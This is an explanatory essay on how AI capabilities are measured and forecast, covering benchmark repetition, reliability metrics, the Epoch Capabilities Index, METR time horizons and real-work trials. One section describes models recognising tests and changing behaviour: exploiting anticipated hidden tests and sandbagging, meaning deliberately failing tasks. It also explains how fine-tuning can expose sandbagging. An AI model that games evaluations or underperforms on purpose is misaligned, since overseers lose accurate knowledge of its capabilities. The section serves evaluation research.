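Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, extended the search for the best case by combining models. They collected ten answers from each of 21 models to each question on 16 benchmarks, then calculated what an oracle, an imaginary selector that always makes the right choice, could achieve.

Averaged over the benchmarks, an oracle that sends each question to the model most likely to solve it would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. Fowler and colleagues corrected this figure for the luck of picking the highest of several noisy averages. An oracle that sees all the answers and keeps a correct one whenever there is one would make 82% fewer errors, raising average accuracy from 82.4% to 95.2%.

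The larger figure depends on a judge that is free and never wrong. If such a judge existed for every question, there would be little need to ask the models. On GPQA Diamond, the test of science questions, the oracle reaches 100% with one answer from each of the 21 models. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so 21 random guesses would include at least one right answer 99.8% of the time. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that the models know the science.

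A realistic judge makes mistakes, which removes much of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer, the accepted answer is right only 66% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. A benchmark's own grader causes a similar problem. If it passes 5% of wrong answers at random, an agent that can't do the task at all has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

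Fowler and colleagues describe the 82% reduction as a gain at matched cost, but in their detailed results the average cost is $9.34, compared with $0.17 for the best single model. They expect a more efficient procedure to cost much less.

The oracle's score is an upper limit on what a group of models could achieve with perfect selection. Perfect selection is nearly possible for some kinds of work. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof with little computation, so one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough. But a patient reading 210 conflicting medical answers has no similar way to tell which are correct.

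### Asking the same question in other words

Repeating one prompt also misses the variation that arises in ordinary use because people phrase the same request differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026). They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each benchmark question several times and used other models to discard versions that changed the meaning. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they kept 902 questions with a median of seven wordings each, including the original.

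The table shows the percentage of questions that the median model answered correctly in the standard wording, in every wording tested, and in at least one. Each median is based on 18 to 21 models. BFCL tests whether a model uses software tools correctly, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Standard wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
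| GSM8K | 93.8 | 77.8 | 97.8 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 68.9 | 93.4 |
| BFCL | 74.2 | 58.2 | 84.1 |
| MMLU | 70.6 | 46.1 | 87.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3 | 18.5 | 76.6 |

Even with a score of 93.8% on GSM8K, the result for about one question in five depended on the wording or the run. The last two columns depend on how many wordings the team tried, because adding more could only lower the "every" column and raise the "at least one" column. Lucky guesses also inflate the last column on MMLU, which is multiple choice.

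Part of the gap on GSM8K may come from variation between runs rather than from wording. When the team reran four models on the same wordings at temperature zero, the number of correct answers changed for between 5.5% and 11.6% of the questions. Some rewordings may also be faulty. People agreed with the automatic check on 97.7% of the GSM8K rewordings they examined. If the remaining 2.3% all changed the question and were spread evenly, about 13% of questions with six rewordings would have at least one that was faulty.

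A separate experiment compared rewording questions with repeating them. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks, with each question worded seven ways and each wording asked five times. Answers differed more often across wordings than across repeats of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen-3 8B's answers on TruthfulQA, for example, differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. Spreading five attempts over five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1 to 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by up to 11. Repeating a single prompt therefore understates a model's best case and overstates its usual case.

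The difference can affect which model someone should choose. Two small Llama models had almost the same average success on MMLU across all wordings. Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to answer a question correctly in five wordings out of five, while Llama 3.1 8B was 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly in at least one. Of 118 pairs of models with similar averages, about half changed order depending on the measure, but only 11 had leads of more than two points in both directions.

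Most of the models in the study were small and answered without extended reasoning, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 perform. A model wrote the rewordings, and real users may phrase things more carelessly.

### Reliability beyond repeated success

Users also need an agent to cope with faults and to signal when it may be wrong. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on practice in aviation and nuclear power to measure these qualities separately. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 general-assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped another 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

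Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the data format, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results. The team used language models to look for harmful mistakes, such as charging a customer the wrong amount.

Overall reliability improved only a little over the two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The agents mostly handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better than older models at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and people need that difference to decide which results to check.

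The finding of slow progress depends partly on how the study defines consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. When an agent improves from no successes in five attempts to four in five, its score falls from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the improved agent. Rabanser and colleagues chose measures like this to separate reliability from ability. Their result therefore doesn't mean that users see as many failures as they did two years ago. Pass^k is a better guide to how often users see failures, because it rises only when an agent succeeds more dependably.

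The study used one scaffold per benchmark and set the temperature to zero where it could, so other setups might give different results. Its advice to require more reliability from agents that work more independently is still sensible, because an agent that gets 90% of its tasks right can be useful to someone who checks its work but unfit to run alone.

### When a model recognises the test

All these measures assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a model may detect signs of a test, such as invented names or an unusually tidy task, and change its behaviour. This can raise its score, as when GPT-5.2 anticipated the hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified.

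A model that recognises a test can also score lower by failing tasks on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the tasks but deliberately fails a quarter of those. It scores 60%, and if it fails the same tasks every time, pass@k stays at 60% for any number of attempts. Repeated runs, which can correct for bad luck, therefore don't reveal this kind of sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers to similar tasks is a better check. If its score then rises much more than the scores of comparable models given the same training, it may have been sandbagging.

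Some developers report that their models wrote during a test that they were probably being tested. These reports appear in system cards, the documents published with new models. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has. A remark also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour. To check, an evaluator can give the model the same tasks with the signs of a test removed and compare the results.

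## Forecasting performance from many tests

Even a carefully repeated test covers only one set of tasks. A model's performance on other tasks has to be forecast, usually from a table of scores in which most models have taken only some of the tests. Item response theory, which was developed in educational testing, suits such tables. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so examiners can compare students who sat different exams.

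### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Under item response theory, the chance that a model succeeds on an item is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models. The ability is latent, which means that nobody observes it directly and the evaluator has to estimate it from results. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can add a floor for guessing, which is 25% with four options.

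The formula explains saturation, in which items are too easy to separate strong models. When a is 1, models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3% on items of difficulty 0, a gap of about one point. On items of difficulty 4, the same models score 50% and 73%, a gap of 23 points.

It also shows how much each item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. An item that the model has probability p of answering correctly adds a²p(1 − p) to the statistical information about its ability, and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. For the model with ability 4, one hundred items of difficulty 0 give a standard error of 0.75, while one hundred items of difficulty 4 give 0.2. About 14 of the easy items provide as much information as one hard item.

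Models that share no test can still be compared if other models link them. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy test. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on a hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%. If the easy test has difficulty 0 and a is 1 throughout, A's ability is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and B's is about 2. B's 27% puts the hard test's difficulty one unit above B's ability, at 3. C's 50% means its ability equals that difficulty, so it is also 3.

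C's estimate depends entirely on B. If B's training data had included some of the hard test's answers and B had scored 50% on it, the hard test would appear to have difficulty 2, and C's estimated ability would fall to 2 even though C's answers had not changed. Real tables have many links between tests, which reduces such errors but doesn't remove them.

The method helps rank models that have taken different tests, but it adds little when every model has taken every test. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, fits an item response model to its agents' results, and the estimated abilities put the agents in almost the same order as their pass rates.

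### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known index of this kind comes from Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, because many developers publish only average scores. The benchmark's average score replaces the chance of success in the formula, and each benchmark gets one difficulty and one slope.

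The dataset contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs and others from developers and outside leaderboards, so the scaffolds and prompts varied. A computer then searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores, without using release dates or computing power.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, since adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to higher values of the index.

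| Index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

Between 140 and 150, ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML does. Above 166, ARC-AGI barely separates them, while WeirdML still does so slightly.

The fitted formula reproduced known scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points, but their table doesn't distinguish error in the fit from error in cross-validation, which tests predictions of scores left out of the fit. Using straight lines instead of a smooth S-shaped curve worked equally well.

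Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But *General capability*, a forum essay on measuring AI progress, argues that modelling assumptions determine the spacing, as they do for IQ. If two curves fit the benchmark scores equally well but space the models differently, the scores can't show which spacing is right, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

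### Changes to the index in 2026

Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty as a reason for the change. Epoch AI publishes the average of these values as the index, with an interval that should contain the true value 90% of the time if the assumptions hold. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of ability. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

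The formula predicts a score of 100% only for a model of infinite ability, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) discusses this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Taken alone, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI implies an index of about 178, whereas 99% implies about 167. The full calculation combines many scores, so the effect on a model's published index should be smaller, but saturated benchmarks can evidently still change it.

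A single overall score also hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, while Astra's 170 on mathematics was a record. To calculate these subject scores, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities, using benchmarks from one subject (*Domain-specific ECI*). For a company choosing a coding model, the software score is more useful than the overall one.

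### Forecasting from the trend

Researchers can use the index to track progress for longer than any single benchmark lasts. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models had gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, since leaving out random groups of them gave a median rate of 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64.

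The trend may not continue. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the results up to September 2024, and its forecast for later results was too low. They chose that date as the hardest case because it was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later calculated that the leading models gained 14 points a year on the current scale from that date, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning.

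The newer trend has also underestimated progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, above what the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Starting from GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150, a gain of 14 points a year would give about 168 in November 2026, roughly 6 points too low.

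Misses like these suggest an acceleration, but the method raises false alarms. Ho and colleagues generated artificial data in which progress never sped up, and their procedure still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. When progress did double in speed, the procedure usually took two or three months to detect the change. The researchers recommend using it to prompt further investigation. In the real data, it detected an acceleration in spring 2024, with progress nearly twice as fast afterwards.

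### Difficulty measured in human working time

A manager can't tell from a value of 174 what work a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar measure, the time a task takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran models on the same tasks. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

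The calculation is item response theory with the difficulties supplied from outside. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

The logarithm of the horizon represents ability, and the logarithm of the human time represents difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares this with the Lexile system for reading, which also ties an abstract ability score to something people can interpret.

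A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of hour-long tasks, so it can't be trusted with an hour's work. If its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, or a fifth as long, which is about the ratio that METR found, then on the same curve it has a 12% chance of completing a ten-hour task and reaches 98% reliability only on tasks of about 40 seconds. These last two figures depend on the curve still being accurate far from its middle, where there may be little data.

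The time is also how long people needed, not how long the model worked. A model may finish an hour-long task in three minutes or spend several hours on it.

Kwa and colleagues studied models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, reaching around 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Growth may have sped up from 2024, with the horizon doubling about every four months. To check the trend on other tasks, they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon also grew exponentially but doubled in less than three months. This result supports rapid growth in general more than any particular rate.

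The horizon can differ greatly between kinds of work. In their survey of long real-world trials, Kapoor and colleagues report that horizons for using a computer by sight are one or two orders of magnitude shorter than for text. So a model with a ten-hour horizon for writing software might manage only tasks of six minutes to an hour when it has to click through menus. A forecast made from one kind of task can be badly wrong for the other.

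Time-horizon measurements also saturate. If the longest tasks in a set take a human eight hours, then on the same curve as before, a model with a horizon of 100 hours succeeds on about 90% of them, and one with a horizon of 200 hours on about 94%. With 20 such tasks, doubling the horizon would add less than one success on average. Evaluators need longer tasks, and paying skilled people to complete them is expensive.

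By late 2026 the measure was widely used and heavily criticized. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, from October, lists statistical objections and extensions, METR's own research notes, and separate doubts about whether the idea of a horizon works outside software. METR has also released a successor to the original task set.

### Converting one measure into another

If the index and the time horizon both track general ability, one should predict the other. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both measures, fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and used it to predict the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation (R² of 0.85). GPQA Diamond, the test of science questions, had an R² of 0.75 alone, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

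FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had a higher correlation (0.97) than the index, but on only about ten models. Ho and colleagues warn that high correlations are much easier to get with so few models.

The comparison with single benchmarks is useful, but release date would be a harder baseline to beat. Newer models tend to have both a higher index and a longer horizon, so a forecast based only on each model's release date might also do well.

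When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, which is 24 points above GPT-5, so at that rate its horizon should be about 28 times as long. This figure is an extrapolation and can't replace a measurement, because none of the models used to derive the rule scored anywhere near 174.

### Rating what a task demands

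The Epoch index estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, so it can't forecast scores on a test that no model has taken. Forecasting is nearly as difficult for a new benchmark on which every model scores close to zero. A score of 2% puts the difficulty 3.9 units above the model's ability if the slope is 1, but only 1.9 units above if the slope is 2, and such low scores can't show which slope is right. Ho and colleagues suspect they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

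In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) estimate difficulty from the task itself. They wrote 18 scales for what a question can demand, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and describes every level up to 5. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

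The ratings give each question a profile of demands. A question about an obscure chemical compound might get 4 for scientific knowledge and 1 for reasoning, while a seating puzzle might get 0 for scientific knowledge and 4 for reasoning. For each demand, the team plotted how often a model succeeded at each level and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeded half the time. This gives each model up to 18 ability scores instead of one.

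The team trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer correctly. Once trained on a model's past results, it can make a prediction for any new question that has been rated. The team tested 15 models, and the predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They were also better than those of predictors that worked directly from the question text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training.

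The comparison with other predictors is more informative than the 88%, because a forecaster who always predicts success is right 80% of the time if the model answers 80% of questions correctly. The advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about what makes a question hard.

The method depends on accurate ratings, and a language model may misjudge the demands of a question it can't solve. The 18 scales may also miss what makes a task hard. Most of the questions were short, while a week-long software project could fail because the agent loses track of a decision from the first day, a problem that rating single questions would not reveal. The published ability profiles are for models released before spring 2025, so a forecaster in late 2026 would have to rerun the questions on current models before using the method.

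### Whether the common factor is model size

All of these forecasts rely on test scores being correlated. Epoch AI found strong correlations between benchmarks whether or not they belonged to the same category, with medians of 0.68 and 0.79 for the two kinds of pair. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index was 0.90, but that figure is inflated because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

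Psychologists find a similar pattern in people's test results and explain it with factor models, which attribute many scores to a few hidden abilities. Language models, unlike people, can differ in size a hundredfold. Factor models don't include size, so when they are applied to language models, their hidden abilities tend to become proxies for it. Scaling laws predict scores from size or computing power but don't account for a test's own errors.

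Kearns combined the two. In his structured capabilities model, the logarithm of a model's size helps to determine several hidden abilities, those abilities determine its scores, and each test has an error of its own. In simplified form,

ability = w × log(size) + model's own deviation

score = loading × ability + test's own error,

where w is how strongly size affects an ability and the loading is how strongly a test depends on that ability. Kearns first converted the scores so that random guessing counted as zero ability and the S-shaped curve became a straight line.

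He used 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language tasks. In an ordinary factor model fitted to the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They seemed to correspond to simple counting and parsing, reasoning and common sense, and keeping track of many steps.

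Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by size, but his own results point to a different cause, because converting the scores was enough to break up the factor. When he fitted a model to the converted scores without any information about size, its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Including size did improve the fit by two standard measures that penalise complexity, but the three main factors were clearly related to size whether or not the model included it.

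The forecasts are a better test. For each of the 19 sets, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining set to learn how scores depended on those abilities, and predicted the top 20%. This resembles forecasting the results of stronger models from those of weaker ones. The table shows the average squared error on the converted scale, where lower is better.

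| Method | Error, all 19 sets | Error without "Temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

The observational scaling law, an earlier method, also summarises scores on other tests but doesn't separate each test's own error. Both methods forecast better than size alone on all 19 sets. Scores on other tests evidently contain information that size does not, which is the strongest support here for forecasting from many tests.

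The advantage of Kearns's method over the older one is much less certain. The newer method did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of that difference came from one set, "Temporal sequences", on which all three methods did badly.

The sample of 4,395 models was also less varied than it appears, because many entries on such leaderboards are slightly altered copies of the same few originals. An earlier study that Kearns describes began with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Every set also used multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show how well the method forecasts performance on long tasks that involve tools.

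### Errors that more tests do not remove

Averaging over many tests reduces independent errors but not errors that all the scores share. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 points and a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging 36 tests reduces the independent error to 1 point but leaves the shared error at 3. Training on multiple-choice questions, for example, can introduce a shared error by raising scores on dozens of benchmarks at once, and the gain would look like ability in the index.

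Ho and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing estimates of models' abilities on nine recent benchmarks that large developers had reported in at least one release with estimates on ten that no large developer had reported. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size, so the result is compatible with no effect or, given how few benchmarks there were, with a modest one. If practice on a general format helps on both groups, this comparison can't detect it.

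Epoch AI accepts that the index shares the faults of its benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) tune them more aggressively to tests. The index may therefore understate the gap between these models and the best closed ones. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which also report unflattering results.

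The choice of benchmarks also matters. Splitting a benchmark in half doubles its weight in Ho and colleagues' method, even though the questions and answers are the same. Including several coding tests with similar tasks has much the same effect.

Even a sound index that gives each model a single ability score can predict some models' results badly. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues' formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

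### Testing a forecast on tasks left out

A forecast deserves trust only after it has predicted results that played no part in making it, and has done so better than a simple baseline. What the evaluator leaves out should match what the forecast is for:

- To fill gaps in a table, leave out single scores at random.
- To predict how a new model will do on existing tests, leave out whole models, including every version of the same original.
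- To predict results on a new kind of task, leave out whole benchmarks, and preferably every benchmark of that kind.
- To predict next year's models, use only results from before a certain date and predict the later ones.

Success at filling gaps is weak evidence of success at the other three. A model's result on a fifth coding test is easy to predict from its results on four others, but a new kind of task may depend on an ability that none of the existing tests measured.

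The baseline should use information that anyone could easily get. For a new model, this might be its release date, its size if the developer has published it, or its average score on other tests. For a new task, it might be the average success rate on the most similar existing task. Suppose an evaluator leaves out all the tests of office work and predicts 20 models' scores on them. An elaborate method misses by 9 points on average, and a straight line that predicts scores from release dates misses by 10. The elaborate method is then barely more accurate than the baseline, even if its predictions correlate well with the results. An average miss of 4 points would show that the method uses relevant information that release dates don't contain.

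The evaluator should also check the stated uncertainty. If a method gives 90% intervals for 100 results that were not used to fit it, about 90 of the results should fall inside them. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend to October 2028 and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They say that a change in what drives progress could make the forecast wrong. Such an interval covers uncertainty about the past trend, and the trend had already changed once in their data.

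Holding out results from real work, instead of from another benchmark, is a much harder test of a forecast. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

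## Testing on real work

Hong's trial at Epoch AI gave the models the actual work instead of relying on a forecast. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results depend heavily on who picks the tasks and who judges the answers.

### Building the test

Suppose a firm of surveyors wants to know whether a model can write its property reports. A random sample of last year's finished jobs is a better test than tasks suggested by staff, who will probably remember the tidy jobs or the strange ones. For each job, the firm needs the client's request, the files the surveyor had at the time and the report the surveyor delivered. It should also list the jobs it leaves out, such as those that need a site visit, because the result won't apply to them.

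The best judges are the senior surveyors who sign off reports. They should say whether they would send each report to the client and, if not, what is wrong with it. They shouldn't know which reports came from a model, so the firm should remove names and match the formatting. It should also mix in reports by its own surveyors, because judges turn down some human work too. Accepting 60% of the model's reports is a poor result if the judges accept 95% of the human ones, but a good result if they accept 65%. Having two judges read some of the same reports shows how often they disagree.

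The firm should record every occasion on which someone helps the model, with the reason, and the cost of each attempt. Let H be the cost of a surveyor's report, m the cost of the model's attempt, r the cost of checking it and w the share of attempts that the judges accept. If a surveyor redoes every rejected report, the average cost is

m + r + (1 − w)H.

This is less than H only if w is greater than (m + r)/H. If a report costs $400, an attempt $10 and a check $70, the model has to succeed more than 20% of the time to save money. The calculation assumes that the checker catches every bad report, and one missed fault could cost the firm far more than $400.

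### What software maintainers would accept

In March 2026 METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, applied much of this design to SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's hidden tests check whether a patch works. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also have to read the code and look after it for years.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI agents had written 296 of these, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 47 were the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The AI pull requests came from five models, ranging from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the AI pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

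METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They didn't count it against a patch if it lacked new tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write them. This made the review slightly more lenient toward the AI patches.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones.

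Before this adjustment, AI acceptance was 34.9 points below the automatic score. After it, the average gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of the tasks, while the maintainers accepted their work on fewer than a quarter, or about a third after the adjustment.

METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 human patches, that figure could be off by about 13 points either way, so the true gap could be from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the original fixes, which would make the human rate too high and the gap too wide. But they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of their rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ, which supports treating these rejections as noise.

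Some of the AI patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, so their automatic scores were close even though GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better prompts might also prevent many of the complaints about quality. The newest model in the study came out in autumn 2025, so the 24-point gap is a poor estimate for agents in late 2026.

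The evidence that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than the automatic score is weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check, it had them review the 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, in which more than half of the 138 hardest tasks had tests that could reject a correct solution.

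Both findings can be right, since faulty tests are most common among the tasks that models keep failing. METR's sample was also small, and one task in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of the failed patches, the adjusted gap would be about 12 points instead of 24. METR's assumption also becomes less accurate as models improve, because a strong model solves most of the fair tasks and a larger share of its failures comes from the unfair ones.

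Some newer benchmarks are designed to imitate a maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks from open-source projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, tests and an AI judge grade each change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. This should reflect acceptance more closely than tests alone, if the AI judge agrees with real maintainers.

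### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests compare models with professionals in many kinds of work, and the same model scored very differently on them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, it did so on only 6.3% of projects.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished example of each. For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's without being told which was which, and took over an hour for each comparison.

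Removing the labels didn't make the test fully blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Presentation also affected the results. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A general instruction to check its files removed them, along with some other formatting errors, and raised the model's win rate by five points.

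Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them, based on their own work | Completed freelance projects |
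| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained evaluators acting as a client |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Later top score (2026) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

The kind of output probably explains much of the difference. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening. It therefore contains a lot of multimedia work, which models handle less well than text. The index also leaves out 41 of Upwork's 64 categories, including work that requires direct contact with clients, so 15.8% isn't the share of all remote work that a model can do.

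The projects' greater length is a less convincing explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that models did not fail more often on projects that had taken people longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time-horizon method therefore fits these projects poorly.

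A model's score also depends on the judging rules. Suppose its work is always worse than the professional's, and each judge independently makes a mistake 20% of the time. If every judgement counts separately, as in GDPval's first results, the model scores 20%. If the majority of three judges decides, it scores about 10%. Judges who only choose between two pieces of work may also prefer the model's even if they don't think it is good enough to pay for.

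Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026 each model had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same setup and scored 8.3%, 7.5 points below Fable 5. That gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so Fable 5 was very probably better at these projects. The two-point gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

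The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a slightly different score for Fable 5, 16.1%. That figure covers only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If the model had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still the highest so far.

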